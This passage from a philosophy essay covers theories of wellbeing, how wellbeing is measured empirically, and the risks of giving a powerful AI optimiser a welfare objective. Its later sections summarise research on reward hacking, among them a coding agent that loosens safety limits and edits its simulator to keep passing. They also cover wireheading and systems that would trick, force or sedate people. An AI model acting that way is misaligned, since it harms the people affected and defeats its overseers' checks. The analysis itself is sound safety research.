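The crib example shows that we shouldn't count the same good twice, but we can avoid doing so without denying that the good exists. A shopper whose groceries come to £20 doesn't add that total to the prices of the items and pay £40, but each item still has a price. On the additive view, a life is like the bill, and good moments matter because they are parts of it.

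Redeemed misfortunes seem to count against Bramble rather than for him. Suppose a patient will have ten minutes of agony tonight, but later events will give it such a fitting place in her life that her lifetime wellbeing will be no lower. A nurse who could prevent the pain without making the rest of the patient's life worse surely has a reason to do so for the patient's sake. If so, how things go at a moment can matter in itself. A defender of Bramble could plausibly reply that agony always lowers lifetime wellbeing to some extent, but then he could not base his argument on fully redeemed agony, because there would be none.

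Bramble has a better argument against Velleman, who holds that people have separate interests in good moments and in a good life, and that neither automatically overrides the other. An old man might make his last months much more comfortable by taking a drug that he spent his career campaigning against. If the comfort is better for his moments and refusing is better for his life, he may have no basis for choosing on Velleman's view. Bramble thinks there is usually a fact about what is best for someone, and that only a single measure of wellbeing can determine it. The additive view also provides a single measure, the sum of the wellbeing in each moment. On this view, if the drug makes the man's last months better and no other period worse, it makes his life better.

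### Whether early sadness can gain value from what follows

For a hedonist, early sadness is like the pain of an operation. Later pleasure can outweigh it, but it would be better to get the same result without the sadness.

Velleman thinks later events can redeem earlier misfortunes. He compares someone who learns a lesson from a personal tragedy with someone who has a similar tragedy and then learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. On the additive view, the two are equally well off. But most people think it especially important to learn from the tragedy itself, and Velleman explains that doing so redeems the tragedy by giving it a meaningful place in the person's life. He says a happy adulthood can make up for a miserable childhood without making the childhood any less miserable.

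A desire theorist might explain the two marriages more simply: the woman who divorced had wanted her first marriage to succeed, and it didn't. Velleman therefore supposes that each woman also had an equally strong wish to start again with somebody else, but never acted on it. Each ending now fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, and Velleman still prefers the ending that rewards effort. This is a problem for a theory that counts only the number and strength of desires, though a desire theorist could give extra weight to desires that people have worked for.

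Even if Velleman is right, redeeming a misfortune only makes it less of a loss. It doesn't follow that the person is better off than if the misfortune had never happened. Nobody would choose ten bad years of marriage over ten good ones just to have something to redeem. His view is encouraging for people who have already suffered, but it gives parents no reason to make a child unhappy for the sake of her later life.

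A rising life doesn't need to start with sadness either. If zero is neutral, a life that goes 2, 4, 6, 8 is pleasant in every period. So is one that goes 6, 7, 8, 9, which totals 30 and also improves throughout. Someone who values improvement for its own sake needs the early years to be worse than the later ones, but they don't have to be bad.

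## How momentary and long-term wellbeing are measured, and where the measures disagree

Philosophers can stipulate that a person's wellbeing is 6 in one period and 7 in the next, but researchers have to ask. The answer depends on whether they ask about this minute, yesterday or the person's life as a whole. Each way of asking suits some theories of wellbeing better than others.

| Method | What people report | Score | Closest theory |
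|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | How they feel now, several times a day | Average of the ratings | Hedonism |
| Day reconstruction | How they felt in each part of yesterday | Average, weighted by time | Hedonism |
| Affect balance | How often they had various feelings, usually yesterday | Average for good feelings minus average for bad ones | Hedonism |
| Life satisfaction, Cantril ladder | Their judgement of their life as a whole | One number, usually from 0 to 10 | Desire theory |
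| Eudaimonic scales | Purpose, growth, relationships and similar things | Total or average for each topic | Objective list theory |

### Feelings during the day

In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at unpredictable times to report how they feel right then. Many psychologists consider this the best way to measure feelings because it relies little on memory. In *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments, Daily Diaries*, Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) compared it with two other methods in 90 Americans aged 50 or over. Six times a day for a week, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how happy and how dejected they had been feeling just before the prompt. A person's score for each feeling was the average of up to 42 ratings.

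The same people also kept a diary, in which they rated their happiness and sadness over the whole day each evening. Once during the week, they used the day reconstruction method, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues introduced in 2004. They divided the previous day into episodes and, for each one, noted what they were doing and who they were with, then rated how happy and how sad they had felt.

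People who reported being happier than others in the phone prompts nearly always did so in their diaries too, with a correlation of at least 0.95 for average feelings. Day reconstruction agreed less closely with the other methods (at least 0.74), perhaps because it covered only one day. The methods agreed much less on how long moods lasted, where the correlation between prompts and diaries was as low as 0.17. An evening diary therefore measures someone's usual happiness well, but it is a poor guide to whether her bad moods linger.

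A score from day reconstruction should weight each episode by its length. Suppose a woman rates an hour's commute at −1, seven hours of work at +1 and a two-hour dinner with friends at +3. The simple average is 1, but the time-weighted average is (−1 + 7 + 6) ÷ 10 = 1.2. Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger also proposed a "U-index", the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state, which is 10% for this woman. The index doesn't depend on how she uses the rating scale, as long as she can tell pleasant from unpleasant, but it counts an hour of boredom the same as an hour of agony.

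The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, advises statistics offices on measuring wellbeing. Its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) explains how to calculate affect balance from nine questions about the previous day, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. People say how much of the day they felt happy, calm and joyful, whether they smiled or laughed a lot, and how much of the day they felt worried, sad, angry, tired and stressed. Affect balance is the average of the four positive answers minus the average of the five negative ones, so someone who averages 6 on the positive questions and 3 on the negative ones has an affect balance of +3.

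This subtraction gives bad feelings the same weight as good ones, so people who think suffering matters more would reject it. The scale also measures how often people had a feeling, not how strong it was, so someone who was slightly sad all day scores worse on that question than someone who spent an hour in despair. Yesterday may also have been an unusual day for a respondent, but the OECD recommends these questions only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, in which unusual days should roughly cancel out.

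### Judgements about a whole life

To measure life satisfaction, interviewers ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole these days, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). For the Cantril ladder, people imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them on step 10 and the worst on step 0, and say which step they are on. An ambitious person may be fairly satisfied with her life but still put herself low on the ladder, because she can imagine a much better life.

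Both questions fit desire theory better than hedonism, since people decide for themselves what to count. An exhausted doctor who has always wanted to practise medicine may give her life a 9. The fit isn't perfect, because being satisfied with your life is different from getting what you want.

The psychologist Carol Ryff developed the best-known eudaimonic scales in 1989. They cover self-acceptance, good relationships, autonomy, purpose in life, personal growth and "environmental mastery", which means managing one's everyday affairs. People rate how strongly they agree with statements about themselves, and researchers add up the ratings for each topic, reversing the scores for negative statements. A common short version has three statements per topic. Ryff's scales are similar to an objective list because she chose the topics, so someone with no interest in personal growth will get a low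 score for it.

Statistics offices often ask a single question instead, about how worthwhile people feel the things they do in their lives are. The OECD treats this as a eudaimonic measure, but people decide for themselves what is worthwhile, so the question is closer to desire theory than Ryff's scales are.

The man whose wife and friends only pretend to love him would report good moods, high satisfaction and warm relationships, so none of these questions would reveal that anything was wrong in his life. Anyone who thinks he lacks something good needs evidence beyond his own answers.

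### Adding up moments

Kahneman proposed building a long-term measure entirely from moments. In *Objective Happiness* (1999), he suggested recording how good or bad a person feels at each moment and combining the ratings by a fixed rule. The total for a period is

*U = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + uₙdₙ*

where each *u* is a rating, with 0 as neutral, and each *d* is how long that feeling lasted. Dividing *U* by the length of the period gives the person's average happiness. Kahneman called this "objective" because the person's own opinion of the period as a whole plays no part in it. The ratings are still subjective.

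The additive view of a life measures wellbeing by adding up ratings of how a person feels from moment to moment. The total makes sense only if the steps between ratings are equal and zero is truly neutral.

People's memory of an experience can differ from the sum of what they felt during it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 men put one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men put the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds and kept it there for 30 more while the temperature rose to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the men did the longer trial first. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

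The longer cold-water trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. But people often remember experiences according to a "peak–end rule": they average the most intense moment and the last one, and largely ignore how long the experience lasted. Suppose the water causes pain of 8 out of 10, which falls to 6 for the last 30 seconds of the longer trial. Under this rule, people would remember the shorter trial as an 8 and the longer one as a 7.

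| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 60 × 8 = 480 | 480 + 30 × 6 = 660 |
| Average of peak and end | (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8 | (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7 |
| Average while the hand is in the water | 480 ÷ 60 = 8 | 660 ÷ 90 = 7.3 |
| Average over the same 90 seconds | 480 ÷ 90 = 5.3 | 660 ÷ 90 = 7.3 |

The rule makes the longer trial look better, even though that trial contains 180 more units of pain. Averaging the pain over the time the hand is in the water does the same, so we can't tell from the men's choices alone which method they used. The average ranks the trials correctly only if it includes the 30 painless seconds after the short trial.

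The men's other answers suggest that they misremembered the discomfort. On average, they rated the longer trial as less uncomfortable overall, though most knew it had lasted longer. Among the 21 whose pain clearly eased at the end, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 men split almost evenly. Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the longer trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone would turn down a dry towel after 60 seconds to keep his hand in slowly warming water. One participant muttered that his choice didn't "seem to make much sense".

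The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, studied 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the examination.

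| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in memory was modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in return rates could easily have been due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

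The trial supports part of the peak–end rule. Patients' memories of the pain barely correlated with how long the procedure took (0.10), but they correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33), so patients seem to have remembered more than the peak and the end. Still, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined many studies and found that the peak and end have a large effect on how people judge past experiences, larger than that of duration.

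Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that doctors face no serious ethical dilemma between causing less pain and leaving a better memory. One reason to agree is that a memory can affect later moments, which also count towards the total. If a few extra minutes of discomfort persuade a patient to come back for a test that catches cancer early, they may well lead to much less suffering overall. But if the better memory has no such benefit, a hedonist should want the tube removed straight away.

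### Whether money buys happiness

The best-known disagreement between measures concerns income. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, used more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. People with higher incomes rated their lives higher on the Cantril ladder, even at the top of the income range. Their feelings on the previous day also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year.

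Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that happiness did not level off at $75,000. He used experience sampling, with over 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans who answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with roughly the same gain. The difference in happiness between people earning $100,000 and $200,000 was therefore about the same as between people earning $25,000 and $50,000.

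Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to explain why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) traces part of the conflict to the Gallup questions, which allowed only yes or no answers. Someone who was content yesterday and someone who was overjoyed both say yes when asked if they felt happy. Among people with high incomes, the average score for positive feelings was already 89% of the maximum, so the survey could hardly detect further improvement, though it could still distinguish unhappy people from the rest.

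They therefore looked separately at happier and unhappier people in Killingsworth's data. They ranked the people in each income group by happiness and compared those at the same point in the ranking across groups. Among the least happy 15% or so, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then almost stopped rising. In the middle it rose steadily, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that income above about $100,000 may not relieve miseries such as bereavement and depression.

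The evidence for a limit even among unhappy people is weaker than it sounds. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the $100,000 threshold came from the older study and was not estimated from Killingsworth's data. The method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold, a straight line fitted about as well as a curve. If happiness levelled off at all, it did so only above $200,000, where there were few people to study.

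All of these differences are small. The typical person in a household earning $250,000 was about five points happier, out of 100, than the typical person in one earning $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. None of these comparisons shows that income causes happiness, since cheerful people may find it easier to earn more.

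So the original contrast between mood and life evaluation came partly from asking yes-or-no questions about mood, but it hasn't disappeared. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* mentions American and German studies that found no relationship between income and happiness in daily life. In the Swedish lottery study, winning also raised life satisfaction more than happiness. This may be because people think about money when they judge their lives but not during everyday activities.

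### Caring for children

Kahneman and his colleagues introduced day reconstruction in a study of 909 working women in Texas. On average, the women felt less positive while looking after their children than while watching television, shopping or preparing food. A hedonist with only these ratings might conclude that parents would be better off watching more television.

Mathew White and Paul Dolan (2009) asked people to rate how pleasant and how rewarding each activity was. Participants rated time with children as relatively more rewarding than pleasant, and watching television as the reverse. A father who spends an evening helping with homework may be bored and irritated for most of it but still consider it the most worthwhile part of his day.

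The finding about mood is less secure than the finding about reward. *In Defense of Parenthood* (2013), by Katherine Nelson and her colleagues, reported that parents felt better while caring for their children than during the rest of their day. The result probably depends on the children's ages and what else the parents had to do. A hedonist can also reply that a sense of reward is itself a pleasant feeling, which a question about happiness may miss. If so, we need better questions about feelings rather than a separate kind of wellbeing.

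### Whether meaning and pleasure are separate

Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King (2008) made a broader version of this argument in *Reconsidering happiness*. They observed that psychologists define eudaimonia in many ways, which makes studies of it hard to compare, and that people who score high on eudaimonic measures tend to score high on hedonic ones. They also worried that calling one kind of happiness "eudaimonic" implies that it is morally superior.

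The psychologist Alan Waterman replied that the relationship goes mainly in one direction. People nearly always enjoy doing things that express who they are, but they also enjoy many things that don't. We would then expect a strong correlation even though the two experiences differ. Richard Ryan and Veronika Huta objected that eudaimonia is a way of living, which may or may not produce good feelings, rather than a kind of happiness.

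Later evidence strengthened Kashdan's case. David Disabato and colleagues, including Kashdan, gave questionnaires to 7,617 people from 109 countries and found a correlation of 0.96 between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing, after allowing for measurement error. With a correlation that high, a researcher who wants to know which people are doing well overall will learn little more from using both measures than from using one.

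The measures can be correlated without capturing the same thing, just as people with long arms usually have long legs. Some people also give high answers to any question about themselves, which raises the correlation. And a correlation across people is little help in deciding how one person should use an evening. A father may score high on both measures in general and still have to choose between a pleasant hour of television and a more meaningful hour helping with homework. The measures can favour different options in a choice like this, even if they almost always agree about who is doing well.

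### What the OECD recommends

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) treats life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia as separate components of wellbeing, each valuable in itself, and recommends measuring all three. It also recommends asking about good and bad feelings separately, because people can have plenty of both in one day. To find out how people felt, it recommends asking about no more than the past 24 hours.

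For surveys with little space, the OECD recommends three questions, which take about a minute. They cover life satisfaction, how worthwhile people find what they do, and how much pain they have had on average over the past seven days. The pain question does not distinguish between physical and psychological pain. If there is room for only one question, the OECD prefers life satisfaction.

Pain is the only feeling covered by this short set of questions. If people in one country are often joyful and people in another are merely comfortable, their answers will differ only to the extent that joy also affects how satisfied they are or how worthwhile their activities seem. A government that relied on these questions would know more about its citizens' suffering than about their pleasure. Most hedonists would not approve of that, though Popper might have.

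By 2023, nearly 90% of OECD countries were collecting data on life satisfaction in national surveys. According to a summary by DevelopmentAid, a third of people in the OECD countries with data that year said they had felt a lot of pain or worry the day before, and a fifth said they had felt a lot of sadness. Compared with before the pandemic, life satisfaction and these feelings had worsened in more countries than they had improved.

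International rankings also depend on the measure. In the *World Happiness Report 2025*, which uses the Cantril ladder, Finland ranked first for the eighth consecutive year. But Gallup has repeatedly found that people in Latin American countries such as Paraguay are among the most likely in the world to say they laughed or enjoyed themselves yesterday. The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first results in 2025, asked more than 200,000 people in 22 countries a wider set of questions, including some about meaning and relationships. Indonesia ranked first, and several rich countries scored higher on life evaluation than on meaning.

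### What a 7 means

All these comparisons assume that people use the numbers in roughly the same way. Two women may both rate their lives at 7 although one is much better off, because she saves 9 and 10 for perfection. Researchers can partly check for this by asking both women to rate the life of the same fictional person. If the woman who is better off gives that life a 4 and the other gives it a 6, the first has rated her own life three points above the fictional one, and the second only one point above. The check assumes that both women picture the fictional life in the same way.

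If the steps on a scale are unequal, averages can mislead even when everyone uses the scale identically. Suppose two people in one village both rate their lives at 5, while two people in another rate theirs at 2 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first village seems better off. But if the steps get bigger towards the top, so that a rating's true value is its square, the averages are 25 and 26.5, and the second village is better off. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that stretching scales in this way could reverse many published findings.

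Answers also depend on how researchers ask. People give higher ratings over the phone than in person, and the OECD advises against asking about wellbeing straight after questions about income or politics. The ratings are still informative, since people who report low satisfaction with their jobs or marriages are more likely to resign or divorce.

People can also change how they use the scale over time. A woman might rate her life at 7 both before and after an illness because she now expects less from a good life. She would seem to have adapted fully, though her life had become worse by her old standards. Some of the apparent recovery after bad events may reflect this kind of change in standards. Researchers can ask her to re-rate last year by her current standards, and the OECD includes a question like this. But if she gives last year a 9, they can't be sure whether her standards have changed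 or she has forgotten what last year was like.

### Why waiting does not make a measure long-term

Asking people how they feel a few years later measures their momentary wellbeing at that time, not their long-term wellbeing. Suppose a student could either train as a doctor or take an easy job, and her average mood in each of the next four years would be as follows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year average |
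|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5.75 |
| Easy job | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A researcher who asks about her mood only in the fourth year will conclude that medicine is better, by 8 to 6. But averaged over all four years, her mood is slightly better in the easy job. If her mood as a doctor stays at 8 for a fifth year, her five-year average in medicine will be 6.2, higher than in the easy job. So a long-term hedonic measure has to cover the whole period, including the bad years at the start, and the result can depend on when the period ends.

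Her life satisfaction is another, separate measure. In her second year of medicine, she might feel terrible most days and still rate her life at 8, because she is becoming what she wants to be. That rating is about her whole life, but she gives it at one moment, using the standards she has at the time. At fifty she might care more about the friends she lost touch with during training, and judge the same years more harshly.

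Even a complete record of a person's moods and satisfaction would leave out what their bad years led to, which Velleman thinks matters.

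## Choosing a welfare objective for a powerful optimiser

People with different theories of wellbeing will usually give the same advice. A hedonist and an objective list theorist would both tell a lonely man to sleep more and call his sister. In surveys, people who score high on hedonic measures nearly always score high on eudaimonic ones, which also suggests that the theories agree in practice. But those surveys cover ordinary lives, and the pattern may not hold if a system maximises one quantity and radically changes how people live.

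### How the gap between proxy and goal widens

Suppose a proxy *M* equals true wellbeing *G* plus an error, where *G* and the error vary independently between options and are each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a system picks the option with the highest *M* out of 10, its *M* will be about 2.2 on average and its *G* about 1.1. With a million options, *M* will be about 6.9 and *G* about 3.4. The gap between them grows from 1.1 to 3.4 because picking the highest *M* from more options also tends to select larger positive errors.

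True wellbeing still improves in this example, but that depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimisation remains useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, nearly all of the winning option's score may come from error. This could happen with wellbeing, because human feelings probably have a ceiling, while nothing similar limits the errors of a program that predicts them.

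Researchers have studied the gap between a proxy and the true goal in language models by letting one large "reward model", a program that scores answers, stand in for the true goal. They train smaller reward models to imitate it and then optimise against the imitations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that larger language models gave better answers overall but showed a very similar gap between the proxy score and the true score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters and imitations with 0.6 to 4 billion. They describe how true performance can level off or fall once optimisation passes a certain point. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy score rose from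 −0.5 to 1.7, while the true score stayed near zero.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation leads to outputs unlike those the evaluator was trained on, where its scores are least reliable. For instance, human ratings of descriptions of picnics and dental appointments give a model little basis for scoring a person with a rewired brain. In an example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), the state with the highest proxy score is the one people value least, and the system becomes practically certain to choose it as optimisation gets stronger. The example proves only that this is possible.

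In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to work out when catastrophe is likely. In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing safety simulations. Most cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then edits the simulator to keep passing. An incompetent agent could not do this. The company can forbid both tricks once it knows about them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

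Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what people really want. The minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. Suppose that optimising an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and that safety requires 0.5. Suppose also that a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about any given outcome. Their formula gives a minimum of about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes, which is easy to supply. They expect the real figure to be vastly larger, because describing even one outcome might take terabytes.

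Their main theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but judgements about wellbeing probably carry over more widely. For example, someone who knows that burns are bad in kitchens also knows they are bad in factories.

### A wellbeing function

Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* discusses giving AI systems a general-purpose wellbeing function, which takes a description of a situation and returns a number for how good it is for people. Its main example is a language model that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) trained for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. For instance, eating a sour apple is more pleasant than eating a sour laundry detergent capsule.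 Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers removed those with substantial disagreement. The model learned from nearly 14,000 pairs to give the more pleasant scenario a higher number.

In the textbook's trolley example, a train is heading for three people, and pulling a lever would divert it to a track where it would hit only one. The model scores "I pull the lever" at −4.6 and "I don't pull the lever" at −7.9. The textbook concludes that, according to the model, pulling the lever increases wellbeing.

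That inference is doubtful, because the workers ranked how pleasant a scenario was for the person in it, and the "I" of the trolley example is standing safely beside the lever. The model may have learned only that doing nothing would feel worse to that person. The textbook also gives a score of −6 for touching a coin to the prongs of a plugged-in charger. If the scores measured everyone's wellbeing, they would imply that risking an electric shock is worse than a death under a train.

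The scores have no natural zero either. Adding 10 to both trolley scores gives 5.4 and 2.1, which fit the workers' rankings equally well. A system can choose between two actions without a zero, but it needs one to judge whether a life is worth living, or whether creating another person would add to the total. The workers also ranked scenarios from the point of view of a typical person in the United States, so a system that maximised these scores worldwide would impose that person's tastes on everyone else.

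### A floor instead of a maximum

A system can also use a wellbeing function to rule out harmful actions while it pursues another task. The textbook calls this an "artificial conscience". The system subtracts a penalty *k* from an action's task value *Q* whenever the action's predicted wellbeing *U* is below a threshold *τ*. In this invented example, *τ* is 0 and *k* is 10.

| Action | Value for the task | Predicted wellbeing | Value after the penalty |
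|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −9 | −2 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 40 | 2 |

The penalty makes the system choose B instead of A. A system that maximised predicted wellbeing would choose D, which would be a bad choice if D is a bizarre situation whose score of 40 is a mistake. The floor avoids this because scoring far above the threshold adds nothing. For the same reason, C gets no credit for being better for people than B.

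Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested floors in 25 text adventure games. They marked every immoral action from 1 to 3 by severity, then added up the marks an agent collected each time it played. An agent with no floor averaged 3.13, and one with a floor on predicted wellbeing averaged 2.44 while getting slightly further in the games. A floor based on judgements of right and wrong did better overall, at 1.90, but the wellbeing floor was better at preventing the worst actions, such as murder (0.040 against 0.054).

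The researchers also replaced the moral floor with a graded penalty that rose with the predicted wrongness of an action. The agent then behaved worse (2.42) and made less progress. They attribute this to the graded penalty letting every small error in the model affect the agent's choices, while a cut-off ignores most of them.

These agents completed less than 4% of the games on average, so the experiment gives little evidence about powerful optimisers. A stronger agent might search for harmful actions that the model wrongly scores just above the threshold. A floor also treats all scores below it the same. With a threshold of −4, both trolley options would get the same penalty, and the system would pull the lever only if that helped with its task.

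### Summed feelings and the experience machine

If the objective is the sum of momentary affect, the system should make every moment as pleasant as possible. The textbook cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. It might be easier to improve all of them with a drug or an electrode, a practice researchers call wireheading, than with better friendships and jobs.

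The contrast thesis may offer little protection. It implies that constant pleasure would fade because we feel only changes, but Pearce's rats pressed their levers for days without apparent boredom, and a system able to rewire brains might also remove habituation. Only the logical version of the thesis would rule out constant pleasure for every possible mind, and the arguments for it fail. A hedonist can object that the system measured the wrong thing if the electrode causes craving without pleasure, but if the pleasure is real, she has to accept that the patient is doing extremely well.

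Nozick's experience machine is a more attractive version of the same offer, because its users think they are writing novels and making friends. But Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that only 29% of people would plug in, while 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Some people therefore seem to object to the machine itself.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010, asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Of those told only that their real life was nothing like their present one, 46% chose to stay. Of those told they were really prisoners, 87% stayed. Even among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half stayed. If people cared only about reality, the prison should have made no difference. Many seem attached to whatever life they think they have, as hedonists suspected. But the groups were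 small, and those who stayed may have been thinking of the friends they would lose rather than of pleasure.

These results lend some support to the hedonist's reply that people distrust the machine out of habit. That reply may save hedonism as a theory, but it does little to make pleasure a safe objective. If 29% of people would plug in willingly, a system that maximised pleasure would have a reason to force or trick the other 71%, because decades of bliss would far outweigh their distress beforehand.

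### Satisfaction, surprise and desire

A system that maximised *reported* life satisfaction could bribe people to answer 10, or alter the answers. A chatbot trained on users' ratings has a similar but milder incentive. Measuring satisfaction with brain scans instead of questions might prevent false reports, but the system could still change people's standards. Someone who has never heard of music, travel or retirement may sincerely put herself on the top step of the Cantril ladder.

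If happiness is prediction error, the easiest way to increase it is to keep expectations low. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent would be happy at every step if its estimate of discounted future reward stayed fixed below *r*/(1 − *γ*), where *r* is the lowest possible reward and *γ* is the discount factor. If the lowest reward is −1 and *γ* is 0.9, this limit is −10. An agent that always expects −20 would then have a happiness of −1 + 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 1 at every step, even if it always received the lowest reward.

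Daswani and Leike note that such an agent wouldn't do anything sensible. But this is less of a problem for a system that manages other people's expectations, because the system does the planning. It could tell patients every morning that they will probably die today, or erase their memories each night so that their comfortable homes kept surprising them. Since a fully informed agent has zero happiness on average, a system with this objective would always have a reason to keep people ignorant.

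If the objective is to satisfy desires, a system could score highly by addicting people to a drug and then supplying it, as in Parfit's example. It could also make people want other things that are easy to supply, such as blades of grass to count. A designer could count only the desires people have now, but then the objective would ignore a woman's desire to play the piano if she came to love it next year. Counting only desires that people would endorse after reflection seems better, as long as the system can't influence the reflection.

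### A list of goods

An objective list could include pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement, so that a wirehead with no friends scores badly. The textbook suggests adding autonomy, the freedom to shape one's own life, which would count against forcing anyone into a machine. But it also raises the question of whether the others would still count as separate goods if they only benefit people who choose and enjoy them.

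Leaving something out of a theory of wellbeing does more harm when a powerful optimiser uses that theory as its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. They prove that if the optimisation converges, everything left out ends up at its lowest possible level. If friendship were left out, for example, the agent would reduce it only because friendship uses time and resources that could increase something in the objective.

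Even a complete list of goods can fail as an objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* finds conditions under which an agent that cares about all the same things as people still produces a catastrophe. One source of trouble is how the objective combines the goods. Two designers could agree on every item on the list and still build systems that would give people very different lives. Suppose a person has 100 hours, and each hour yields 3 points of pleasure, 2 of knowledge or 2 of friendship. If the objective adds the points, the best plan is to spend all 100 hours on pleasure. If it multiplies the three totals, the best plan is to spend about 33 hours on each.

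### A reward that levels off

All of these objectives cause trouble partly because more always counts as better. Tranquilism suggests an alternative. On that view, a moment with no cravings can't be improved, so a system would gain nothing from replacing calm with ecstasy.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether rewards that level off prevent wireheading in learning agents. In the main task, an agent on a small grid had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1. It also had three "needs", for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, usually grew over time, and fell when the agent did the relevant thing.

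At each step, the agent received an extra reward equal to the fall in *D*, the sum of the squares of its three needs. *D* started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and could not go below zero. Any rise in *D* reduced the agent's reward by as much as it gained when *D* fell back, so its total reward from relieving its needs could never exceed 0.75.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero without changing anything else. With this action, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, agents learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

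Agents could earn more reward by completing the task than by abandoning it. Metoyer calculated that in all 200 layouts checked, an agent could reset its needs once or twice and still reach the goal, for a total reward of at least 1.46. The trained agents got about 0.7. They had failed to learn the task and still acted almost at random. They used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps in the main task, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random, so they hadn't learned to reset constantly either. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that random resets already provided nearly all the available relief, which drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

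In one setup, agents with no needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, and agents that could reset their needs learned it in 1. A penalty of 0.01 for each reset raised that to 3 runs, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep failing with the 0.1 penalty. Nine of Metoyer's 23 preregistered hypotheses were not supported.

The experiment used two small tasks and one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout, and the reset was always available. A more capable agent might find the better strategy of resetting once and then solving the task, so we can't conclude that a capped objective would fail in a powerful system. But a cap clearly isn't enough to make an objective safe, because even a system that optimised a tranquilist objective perfectly could reach the cap by sedating everyone.

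### The weight on suffering and the time horizon

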